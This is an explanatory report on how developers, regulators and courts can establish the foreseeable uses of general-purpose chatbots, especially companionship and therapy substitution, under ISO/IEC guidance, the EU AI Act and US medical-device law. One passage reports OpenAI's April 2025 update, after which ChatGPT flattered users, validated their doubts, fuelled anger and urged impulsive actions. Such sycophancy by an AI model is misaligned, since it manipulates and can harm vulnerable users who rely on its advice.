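# Establishing the reasonably foreseeable uses of a general-purpose AI model from evidence

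## What it means to call a use foreseeable

A use of a product is reasonably foreseeable if a careful maker would expect it on the evidence available at the time, whether or not the maker intended it. The idea comes from product safety, where it is fairly easy to apply. A company that makes drills can list what a drill is for, and can guess that some people will also use one to stir paint. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no such list, because the model can do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. The same model drafts contracts, marks homework, debugs code and keeps people company. Nobody advertised some of these uses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had begun to turn to ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, for "deeply personal advice", which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and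 had not made a primary focus.

Regulators, courts and auditors ask developers which uses they intended and which they should have expected. That question can be hard to answer for companionship use, which means talking to a chatbot for its company, friendship or romance, and for therapy substitution, which means using a chatbot for help with mental health in place of professional care. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is not designed for emotional support, then analyses 131,484 conversations in which people came to it with emotional or psychological needs. In *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, an app whose maker markets it as a companion. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used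 Replika as a writing assistant despite its marketing. The researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, so their sample cannot show how common either use is.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The standard vocabulary comes from the definitions in *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act. The model is the trained component that can do many tasks, and the system is the product a person uses, with the model inside it. The European Commission counts an interface as a component of a system, so adding even a chat window can turn a model into a system. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, free or for money. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than private life. A clinic that offers patients a chatbot on its website is a deployer, but a patient who chats with it at home is not.

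Several providers can therefore build on one model, each with different intentions. Suppose a start-up builds a companion app on a large company's model. The start-up intends the model to be used for companionship, but the large company may never have mentioned that use and may see little of what the app's customers type.

### Where the phrase comes from

The standard definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is in Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (third edition, 2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft safety standards. It covers use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A use can qualify even if the instructions forbade it and nobody meant any harm. Drafters must also consider unintended uses that they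 could readily predict from the collective experience of users, with particular attention to people whose age or mental condition puts them at greater risk. Under the guide, designers should consider known human behaviour even when the supplier objects that customers are using the product wrongly.

The guide also defines intended use, as use in line with the information that comes with the product or, where there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage". The information that comes with a chatbot is often very broad. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that OpenAI's goal for ChatGPT is to help users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". Read literally, this covers someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, so some of the personal advice that OpenAI had not focused on was within its stated purpose. A provider that gives no information gains little under Guide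 51, because intended use then depends on common practice.

In *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, CEN and CENELEC (2021) tried to clarify terms that European standards writers had used inconsistently. Their non-binding guidance adds a category of "other expected use", which the maker's information does not cover but which nobody would call misuse. It also adds abuse, meaning use that the maker could not reasonably anticipate or that the user knows to be unlawful. In their scheme, "reasonably foreseeable use" always includes intended use and other expected use, but includes foreseeable misuse only in some fields. ISO/IEC note that people in consumer safety increasingly use the phrase to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This broader sense suits general-purpose models better, because their unadvertised uses are so hard to distinguish from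 misuses.

### Four uses of one chatbot

A provider might advertise a chatbot for writing, study and coding, and state in its terms that the chatbot does not replace professional care.

- Intended use: a student asks the chatbot to explain a proof.
- Foreseeable use that the provider did not intend: a widower talks to it every evening about his day. The provider never offered this and never ruled it out.
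- Foreseeable misuse: a woman with depression stops seeing her therapist and relies on the chatbot, although she has read the terms. She acts in good faith, and people predictably choose help that is cheap and always awake.
- Unforeseeable use: a family leaves the voice mode running all day because their parrot has learned to argue with it.

Serious examples of unforeseeable uses are hard to find, because once a newspaper has reported a use, a careful developer can expect it to happen again. Whether a use is foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it. A developer could always expect that someone would confide in the model, but not that someone would confide in it about a particular crime, in Welsh. Disagreements about foreseeability are therefore often about which description to use, and the sensible level of detail is usually the one at which the developer could have done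 something about the use.

AI researchers tend to use "misuse" differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by ASIS International, defines risks from misuse as those that arise when someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or commit crimes. CEN and CENELEC would class most of that as abuse. A developer can therefore have a large misuse team, in the AI sense, that has never considered uses where nobody intends harm, such as the case of the woman who left her therapist.

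### Foreseeing a use and foreseeing a harm

In the ISO/IEC sequence for risk assessment, the assessor first identifies the likely users, then the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then each hazard (a potential source of harm) that arises in use. The assessor then estimates the risk and reduces it if it is too high. Under this sequence, the assessor would list companionship as a use and later consider emotional dependence, or a chatbot's agreement with a user's paranoid belief, as something that might go wrong.

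A developer can foresee a hazard but miss the use that makes it serious. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and it completed the release the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. By OpenAI's account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release tracked it. The company therefore had some idea of the hazard, but it seems to have underrated the use that made it serious. Excessive praise might do far more damage when a user is planning to stop taking medication than when they are writing a cover letter.

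The reverse mistake is to know that people confide in the product but never ask what harm could follow. Whether a use occurs and whether it causes harm require different evidence. Conversation records can establish that people use the model for companionship, but a large number of such conversations does not prove that anyone is worse off. Showing that requires clinical studies, incident reports or tests of the model's replies. A rare use can still matter more than a common one, because ISO/IEC define risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability.

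### What someone could have known beforehand

Every claim that a use was foreseeable needs a date, because foreseeability depends on the evidence that existed at the time, and almost any use looks obvious after a tragedy. CEN and CENELEC tell standards writers to draw on past use of the same or a similar product, information about accidents and knowledge of common human behaviour. Much of this evidence is outside a developer's own records. OpenAI may well have seen little personal advice on ChatGPT in early 2024, but Replika had been on the market since 2017. Manoli and colleagues report that it grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024. The comparison is imperfect because Replika's users, unlike ChatGPT's, had chosen a companion, but Replika is still the kind of similar product that a careful developer would have looked at.

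The date at which foreseeability is judged also moves as a provider updates its model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model behind ChatGPT in about a year, and it could use what it learned from each one before releasing the next. A use that a provider could not reasonably have foreseen at launch might be foreseeable six months later.

A developer's surprise also does not show that a use was unforeseeable. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) looks back on two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for threats such as misleading political content and malware. It then met misuse that it "either didn't anticipate" or had anticipated but expected less of. Two examples that had figured less in its early risk assessments were spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. Such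 spam was already familiar to email users in 2020, so this use was foreseeable. Still, OpenAI's distinction between failing to anticipate a use and underestimating its extent is useful, because predicting that a use will occur is much easier than predicting how much of it there will be.

### ELIZA as early notice

The evidence that companionship and therapy are foreseeable uses goes back to the 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that looked for a keyword in a typed sentence and rearranged the sentence by rule. If a user typed "I am" followed by other words, the program could reply "How long have you been" and repeat those words. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can ask a patient about boats without seeming ignorant of them, so the program needed no knowledge of the world. He was not trying to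 provide therapy. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that he wanted a platform for research on how people and machines interpret each other, and was not trying to build a chatbot either.

People confided in ELIZA even when they knew it was a program. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. At the time, he offered the story as proof of how well the program kept up its illusion. By his 1976 book, quoted in Berry and Ciston (2024), he had become alarmed and wrote that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he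 explained how the program worked, which suggests that a provider's disclaimer may not prevent this use. Weizenbaum also later told an interviewer that, early on, psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, kept urging him to develop the program for psychiatric purposes.

This evidence is thin. It is one man's recollection, and the set-up invited confidences, because the instructions for a first session were to pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist. Berry and Ciston have wondered whether the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's published transcript was a composite of several users, though they consider it clear that the secretary did use the program. But a careful developer needs only a few credible cases to know that people will confide in a program, even a crude one. The developer cannot learn from those cases whether one user in ten or one in ten thousand will do so, and can learn little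 from them about harm.

### Defining the uses so that figures can be compared

Estimates of how many people use chatbots in these ways differ, partly because researchers count different things. Four terms need to stay apart.

| Use | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Talking to a chatbot for its company, friendship or romance | Chatting every evening because nobody else is home |
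| Emotional support | Seeking comfort or help in coping with feelings | Typing out a panic the night before an exam |
| Personal advice | Asking what to do in one's own life | Asking whether to move back in with one's parents |
| Therapy substitution | Using a chatbot for help with mental health in place of professional care | Working through depression with a chatbot and seeing no therapist |

One conversation can fit several rows of the table, and published categories rarely match the rows exactly. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reproduces the instructions given to the company's automated classifier, which define companionship as seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or mutual emotional connection. Romantic and sexual roleplay are separate categories, so a count of "companionship" alone leaves out part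 of what the word covers in the table. Anthropic planned to separate psychotherapy from counselling but dropped the plan after a pilot because the two overlapped too much. It also let a conversation have more than one label. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also had the advice label, so adding the categories together counts many conversations twice.

A change of definition can look like a change in behaviour. In the 2025 study, Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", a category covering advice on relationships, coaching, counselling, companionship and roleplay. In a study of conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations (roughly 38,000 of 639,000). These figures are not evidence that such use doubled, because the 2026 definition included legal and financial questions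 and the researchers had filtered the sample for unique users.

Therapy substitution is the hardest of the four to measure, because whether someone uses the model in place of a therapist depends on facts outside the chat. Anthropic's counselling category covers help with coping and treatment as well as ordinary marital or career problems. A transcript may show a person practising a breathing exercise, but it usually won't show whether they are practising between sessions with a therapist, have stopped seeing one, or could never afford one.

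### What depends on the answer

A provider's intended purpose largely determines how the law classifies its product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression faces different rules than the same chatbot sold for homework. The details in the EU are recent, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk as a draft of 19 May 2026. Foreseeable uses, including foreseeable misuse, determine how far a risk assessment has to reach. A provider that leaves companionship off its list of foreseeable uses will probably never test how its model replies to a user who calls it their only friend. Questions of liability come after someone has been hurt, when a court asks whether the company should have expected the use, the harm or both, and what it would have found if it had looked.

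## How the EU AI Act treats intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly once a system is classed as high-risk, because its provider must then consider how people will predictably misuse it. The provider of a chatbot that is not high-risk has no general duty under the Act to study foreseeable misuse. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended wording.

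### The two definitions

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Intentions that the provider does not state in this information do not count. On the face of the definition, neither does what customers actually do with the product. ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses common patterns of use when a product comes with no information, but Article 3(12) has no such provision, so the intended purpose of a vaguely described chatbot is unclear.

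Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The wording on human behaviour closely follows Guide 51, but the Act adds interaction with other systems. This addition matters for general-purpose models because their prompts may come from another company's software. For example, a chatbot sold for planning meetings could end up answering messages about a bereavement because a customer's AI agent forwarded them.

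The Act has no equivalent of CEN and CENELEC's term "other expected use", which means a use that the provider neither offered nor ruled out. The widower's evening chats with a study-and-coding chatbot probably count as foreseeable misuse under the Act, although few people would call them misuse.

### What each term does in the Act

Article 6 classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when its use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The second is when the system is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Nearly every entry in Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose, so even common misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because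 it performs a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider relying on the exemption must document its reasoning before release.

A chatbot sold to schools for marking essays is high-risk under the Act because Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Some pupils will also confide in it, which its provider never intended. Under Article 9, the provider has to identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It should therefore evaluate the risk to a pupil who writes about self-harm and receives only feedback on their writing.

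Article 9 requires a provider to adopt measures against the risks found in its risk-identification step, but that step mentions only the intended purpose. Taken literally, this means that a provider must evaluate the risks of misuse but need not reduce them. A court would probably reject this reading, because Article 9 also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, and Article 14 requires human oversight to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. Article 9 is still limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The tests it prescribes also concern the intended purpose, so a provider could complete them without simulating a distressed pupil.

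Article 13 requires instructions that state the intended purpose and warn of known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These instructions go to the deployer, which in the example is the school. The pupils would see the warning only if the school passed it on.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, but its definition of post-market monitoring refers to "experience gained from the use" of a system and doesn't mention purpose. Monitoring only the advertised uses would be hard to reconcile with that definition. Under Article 9, providers must also evaluate any other risks that the monitoring data reveal. If the school chatbot's records showed pupils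 confiding in it at night, its provider would have to return to the risk assessment.

A company further down the supply chain can change the intended purpose. Suppose a clinic offers a general-purpose chatbot to patients as a treatment, in a way that makes it high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), the clinic becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A start-up that builds its own high-risk app on a supplier's model is a provider from the outset. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and access the supplier will give.

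### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Paragraph 10 of the draft places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose by definition, so it seems that a use that counts as misuse could never make a system high-risk.

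For systems with several purposes, however, including general-purpose ones, a use can move from one category to the other under paragraph 12. If the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The draft adds that this applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Foreseeability, which is part of the definition of misuse in Article 3(13), is therefore also a reason to treat a use as intended.

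Suppose a provider's records show that thousands of managers paste CVs into its chatbot and ask whom to interview. Annex III covers filtering job applications, but the legal result depends on how the provider has presented the chatbot.

| How the provider presents the chatbot | Status of CV screening under the draft | Effect on classification |
|---|---|---|
| A coding tool, with recruitment excluded in every document | Foreseeable misuse | Does not make the chatbot high-risk |
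| An assistant for any office task, with no exclusions | Deemed intended | High-risk |
| An assistant for any office task, with recruitment excluded in the terms of service but shown in the adverts | Deemed intended | High-risk |

The records are the same in every row. For the coding tool, they show the misuse was predictable. For the office assistant, they help show that CV screening was feasible and foreseeable, and so within the purpose the provider left open. A provider would gain little by refusing to look at its records, because the draft bases foreseeability on the system's functions and capabilities, which outsiders can test.

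The exclusion in the terms of service fails because Article 3(12) counts advertising as well as instructions as evidence of intended purpose, and customers are more likely to have seen the adverts. Under the draft, stating an exclusion is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. A general assistant can still stay out of the high-risk class if its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

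Paragraph 12 does not expressly require the provider to block those uses. A provider whose documents are fully compliant might therefore avoid responsibility even if its records contain many CVs, which seems too lenient. A regulator could reply that a provider that knowingly keeps serving recruiters has positioned its product for them, but the draft does not settle the point.

### Objections and the state of the text

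Providers can reasonably object to paragraph 12 because Article 3(12) refers to uses that the provider has specified, and a provider that doesn't mention a use hasn't specified it. The 2026 amendments give this objection some support. Under the new Article 5(1a), a company may not market an AI system whose intended purpose is to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also may not market a system that lacks adequate safeguards if the system's design makes that outcome reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Lawmakers thus made foreseeability an alternative to intended purpose in Article 5, but left it out of Article 6. A provider could add that almost any capable chatbot can filter CVs or mark essays, so paragraph 12 would make a great many of them high-risk by default.

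In the Commission's favour, a company that advertises a product for any use has arguably specified every use, and the opposite rule would reward vague marketing. Article 75(2) also refers to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, so lawmakers evidently expected some general systems to have such purposes. The disagreement depends on whether an open-ended offer counts as an offer of each use within it. The Commission's answer is convincing for a provider that invites businesses to use its chatbot for any task, but less convincing for one that has said little about uses.

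Commentary for businesses has focused on the draft's breadth. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft may capture more AI systems in regulated products than businesses had assumed, and that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

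The Commission extended the consultation deadline for its draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable, but that page still gives the June deadline, so it probably predates the extension. No final text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the Commission's website still presents the guidelines as a draft.

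### Companionship

Companionship is not one of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III, which are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Paragraph 12 doesn't change this, because it only brings high-risk uses within the intended purpose. A provider can therefore advertise its chatbot as a companion without the chatbot being classed as high-risk, but suggesting it for shortlisting job applicants would put it in that class.

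Emotion recognition is the closest entry. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so the entry doesn't cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words alone. It could cover a voice companion whose provider intends it to infer sadness from the sound of a user's voice. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft treats smartwatch systems as high-risk if they detect feelings from data such as heart rate.

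Article 7 lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses, and several of the criteria it must weigh would favour adding companionship. These include how widely people use a system or are likely to, documented harm, and the vulnerability of those affected. Evidence of actual use would therefore count, whatever providers say they intended. But the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas, and companionship fits none of them well. A new area would need legislation. Under Article 112, the Commission must report on the need for new areas by 2 August 2028.

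Some rules apply to companion chatbots whatever their classification. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 5 prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, so a provider can breach it without intending to distort behaviour. The test is still demanding, and ordinary emotional dependence would often not meet it.

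### Therapy

Annex III does not list therapy either, though it includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. A therapy chatbot is more likely to be classified as high-risk through Annex I, which includes the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. This happens if the chatbot is itself a medical device and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Both conditions depend on device law, which has its own test of intended purpose.

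This limits the legal effect of evidence of use under the AI Act. The European Commission notes in its draft on regulated products that Article 6(1) does not extend product-safety laws to products they did not already cover. If millions of people use a general chatbot in place of a therapist, paragraph 12 cannot make it a medical device for that reason. The high-risk rules can apply only if medical device law already covers the chatbot.

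Part of a therapy app can also be high-risk as a safety component. Under the draft, harm to health includes mental harm, for example trauma serious enough to make everyday activities much harder for someone. Suppose a therapy app is a medical device that needs outside assessment, and it contains a separate AI system that detects suicidal messages. That system would be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm to health. The same system inside a general chatbot would not be a safety component, because the chatbot is not a regulated product.

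The 2026 amendments left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so high-risk AI devices still have to meet the Act's requirements as well as those of device law. The new Machinery Regulation is in Section B, to which few of the Act's articles apply. A new Article 2(13) may reduce the requirements for devices, because it allows limits on particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has to specify these limits by 2 August 2027. Device law could then replace some of Article 9's requirements, possibly including the analysis of misuse.

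### Dates and missing standards

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the amending Regulation's entry into force. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to when supporting measures were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The original eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
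| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Most of the duties concerning foreseeable misuse are therefore not yet in force. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, apart from special rules for public authorities. This exemption may not last long for chatbot providers because they update their models often, though the Act does not settle whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

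Providers also lack a harmonised standard on how to identify foreseeable misuse under Article 9. A provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that support the high-risk rules. By October 2026 only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

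### Models with systemic risk

The duties on general-purpose models do not depend on intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines for systems only. A model's provider must keep technical documentation and tell the companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

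In defining systemic risk, the Act applies foreseeability to effects. Systemic risk includes risk from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health, safety or fundamental rights, on public security, or on society at large. A risk can therefore qualify even if the provider never advertised the use behind the harm. But the definition covers only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

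Companionship fits this definition poorly. ELIZA and Replika show that the use is not specific to advanced models, but the risk might be. A model that remembers months of conversation and argues persuasively could foster dependence or reinforce a delusion far more effectively than a script that repeats a user's words. A provider that wanted to leave companionship out of its assessment would need evidence that its newest model is no more harmful as a companion than older ones.

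Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to consider expected use at several points. In a report on each model, they must describe how people have used it and how they expect people to use it. Their evaluations must match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in planned products. They must also consider how companies have built similar models into products, if they know of such products and cannot rule out a similar use of their own model. The chapter's examples of monitoring after release include collecting user feedback and watching public forums and social media for patterns of use.

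These provisions could produce much of the evidence needed to study companionship, but their purpose is to assess systemic risk. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would not usually cover a single lonely user. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and could consider widespread emotional dependence as one of these.

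The Code also requires providers to put named people in charge. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give those people adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information. An employee who owns the risk of manipulation but cannot see how people use the model would lack the access to information that Commitment 8 requires.

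## When a general chatbot counts as a therapy device

In the United States, the EU and Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A chatbot does not become a device merely because it can imitate a therapist, even if millions of people confide in it. How people use a product can still be evidence of its maker's intent, and American law allows more use of that evidence than European law does.

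A company may have to run clinical trials and obtain authorisation before it sells a medical device, and report injuries afterwards. Device law imposes none of these obligations on a chatbot that is not a device, even if many depressed people rely on it.

### Objective intent in the United States

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an article intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the Act, and its rule 21 CFR 801.4 sets out whose intention counts and what can prove it. The current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of the persons legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA therefore infers intent from outward evidence and need not find out what executives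 privately hoped.

| Evidence the rule admits | What it might be for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Labelling, advertising, and oral or written statements | An advert that promises relief from depression |
| Design or composition | A built-in therapist persona that scores the user's symptoms |
| Circumstances of distribution | Sales through psychiatric clinics |
| Known use for a purpose that the maker neither labels nor advertises | Company records of users managing panic disorder with it |

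The FDA added the words "design or composition" to its rule on intended use in 2021. The agency explained that the addition reflected its existing policy, in a passage quoted in Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021). A model's general ability to discuss depression is probably weak design evidence of intended use, because the same training lets it discuss divorce law and baking. Choices that a developer makes for a specific purpose, such as giving the model a therapist persona, are stronger evidence.

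A product's intended use can change after it goes on sale. A seller who intends a different use from the supplier's must provide adequate labelling for that use. A clinic that resold a general chatbot as a treatment for panic attacks would have to label it for that purpose, and could also become its provider under the EU's AI Act.

### Whether knowing about a use amounts to intending it

American doctors may use an authorised device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, and device makers feared that merely learning of such use could put them in breach of the rule. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts how the FDA proposed dropping the rule's knowledge clause in 2015, kept it in 2017, and published a new proposal in 2020 after a "firestorm" of criticism.

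Under the FDA's final rule of 2021, a firm's knowledge of how its device is used can still be evidence of intended use, with one exception. The FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use its device that way. The exception covers only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, and devices exempt from premarket notification.

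The provider of a general chatbot cannot rely on this exception, because the chatbot is not an authorised or exempt device and a user who writes to it about panic attacks is not a health care provider. Even if psychiatrists recommended the chatbot to their patients, it would still not be the kind of device that the exception requires.

Knowing that people use a chatbot in place of therapy doesn't necessarily make it a device. Under the rule, known use "may" show intent. The FDA could argue that knowledge of consumer use can be enough by itself, because the exception is limited to professional use. A provider could answer that the exception settled a dispute about doctors and left the question open for everyone else. It could add that knowing about a use is different from intending it. For example, brewers know that some people drink beer to get to sleep, but beer isn't regulated as a treatment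 for insomnia.

The provider has the better argument if the only evidence is that it knew about the use, but there will often be other evidence. Suppose a provider learns from its records that many users are managing depression with its chatbot, and then adds a nightly mood check and a course of exercises for low mood. Together, the records and the new features are fairly strong evidence of medical intent. If the provider had instead trained the model to suggest seeing a doctor, the same records would be much weaker evidence.

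Whether a chatbot counts as a therapy device also depends on what people discuss with it. Anthropic could hardly deny knowing that people seek counselling from Claude, since it has published the counts. But those counts include conversations about marital and career problems, which are not diseases, so they overstate the use relevant to device law.

The knowledge clause also creates an awkward incentive. Taken literally, it favours a provider that never sorts its conversations by topic over one that studies them, because it refers to what a firm knows and does not mention what a careful firm would have found out.

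### The exemption for wellness products

In December 2016, Congress excluded from the device definition software functions that are intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to the diagnosis or treatment of disease. The FDA also has a policy of not examining whether low-risk wellness products are devices or comply with device rules. The current version, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), is not binding. It replaced the 2019 version on 6 January 2026.

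A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and others. The wording of a claim can decide the first point:

- A company may claim that its app helps people manage stress or boosts their self-esteem.
- It may claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".
- It may not claim that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder.

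A product is not low-risk if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of such technology include lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain. None of the examples involves harmful advice, so the guidance helps little in deciding whether a chatbot that encourages a delusion is low-risk. It does recommend checking whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type, and the FDA already has a device category for computerised behavioural therapy. A wellness chatbot that delivered a full course of such therapy would be rather like the products in that category.

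The 2026 version also lists features that disqualify a product if they appear in its labelling, advertising, user interface or "functionality". They include references to specific diseases and treatment guidance intended to direct medical management. The list appears in a passage about wearable sensors, so the FDA may not have had chatbots in mind. If the list does apply to chatbots, it would disqualify almost any capable one, because such a chatbot will readily name a disorder and explain the treatments. The list is also hard to reconcile with the permitted claim about anxiety. The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that the revision creates some ambiguities.

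The wellness policy applies only to products whose intended uses are limited to wellness, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot that also writes code and plans holidays. The chatbot would still have to meet the statutory definition to count as a device.

### The advisory committee of November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding "broadly available generative AI tools", according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee considered only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, so it gave no opinion on whether ChatGPT is a device.

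The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none were for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that don't use AI, typically for prescription use. The summary also describes apps that may be devices but that the FDA chooses not to regulate because the risk is low. One offers a "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis who feel more anxious than usual.

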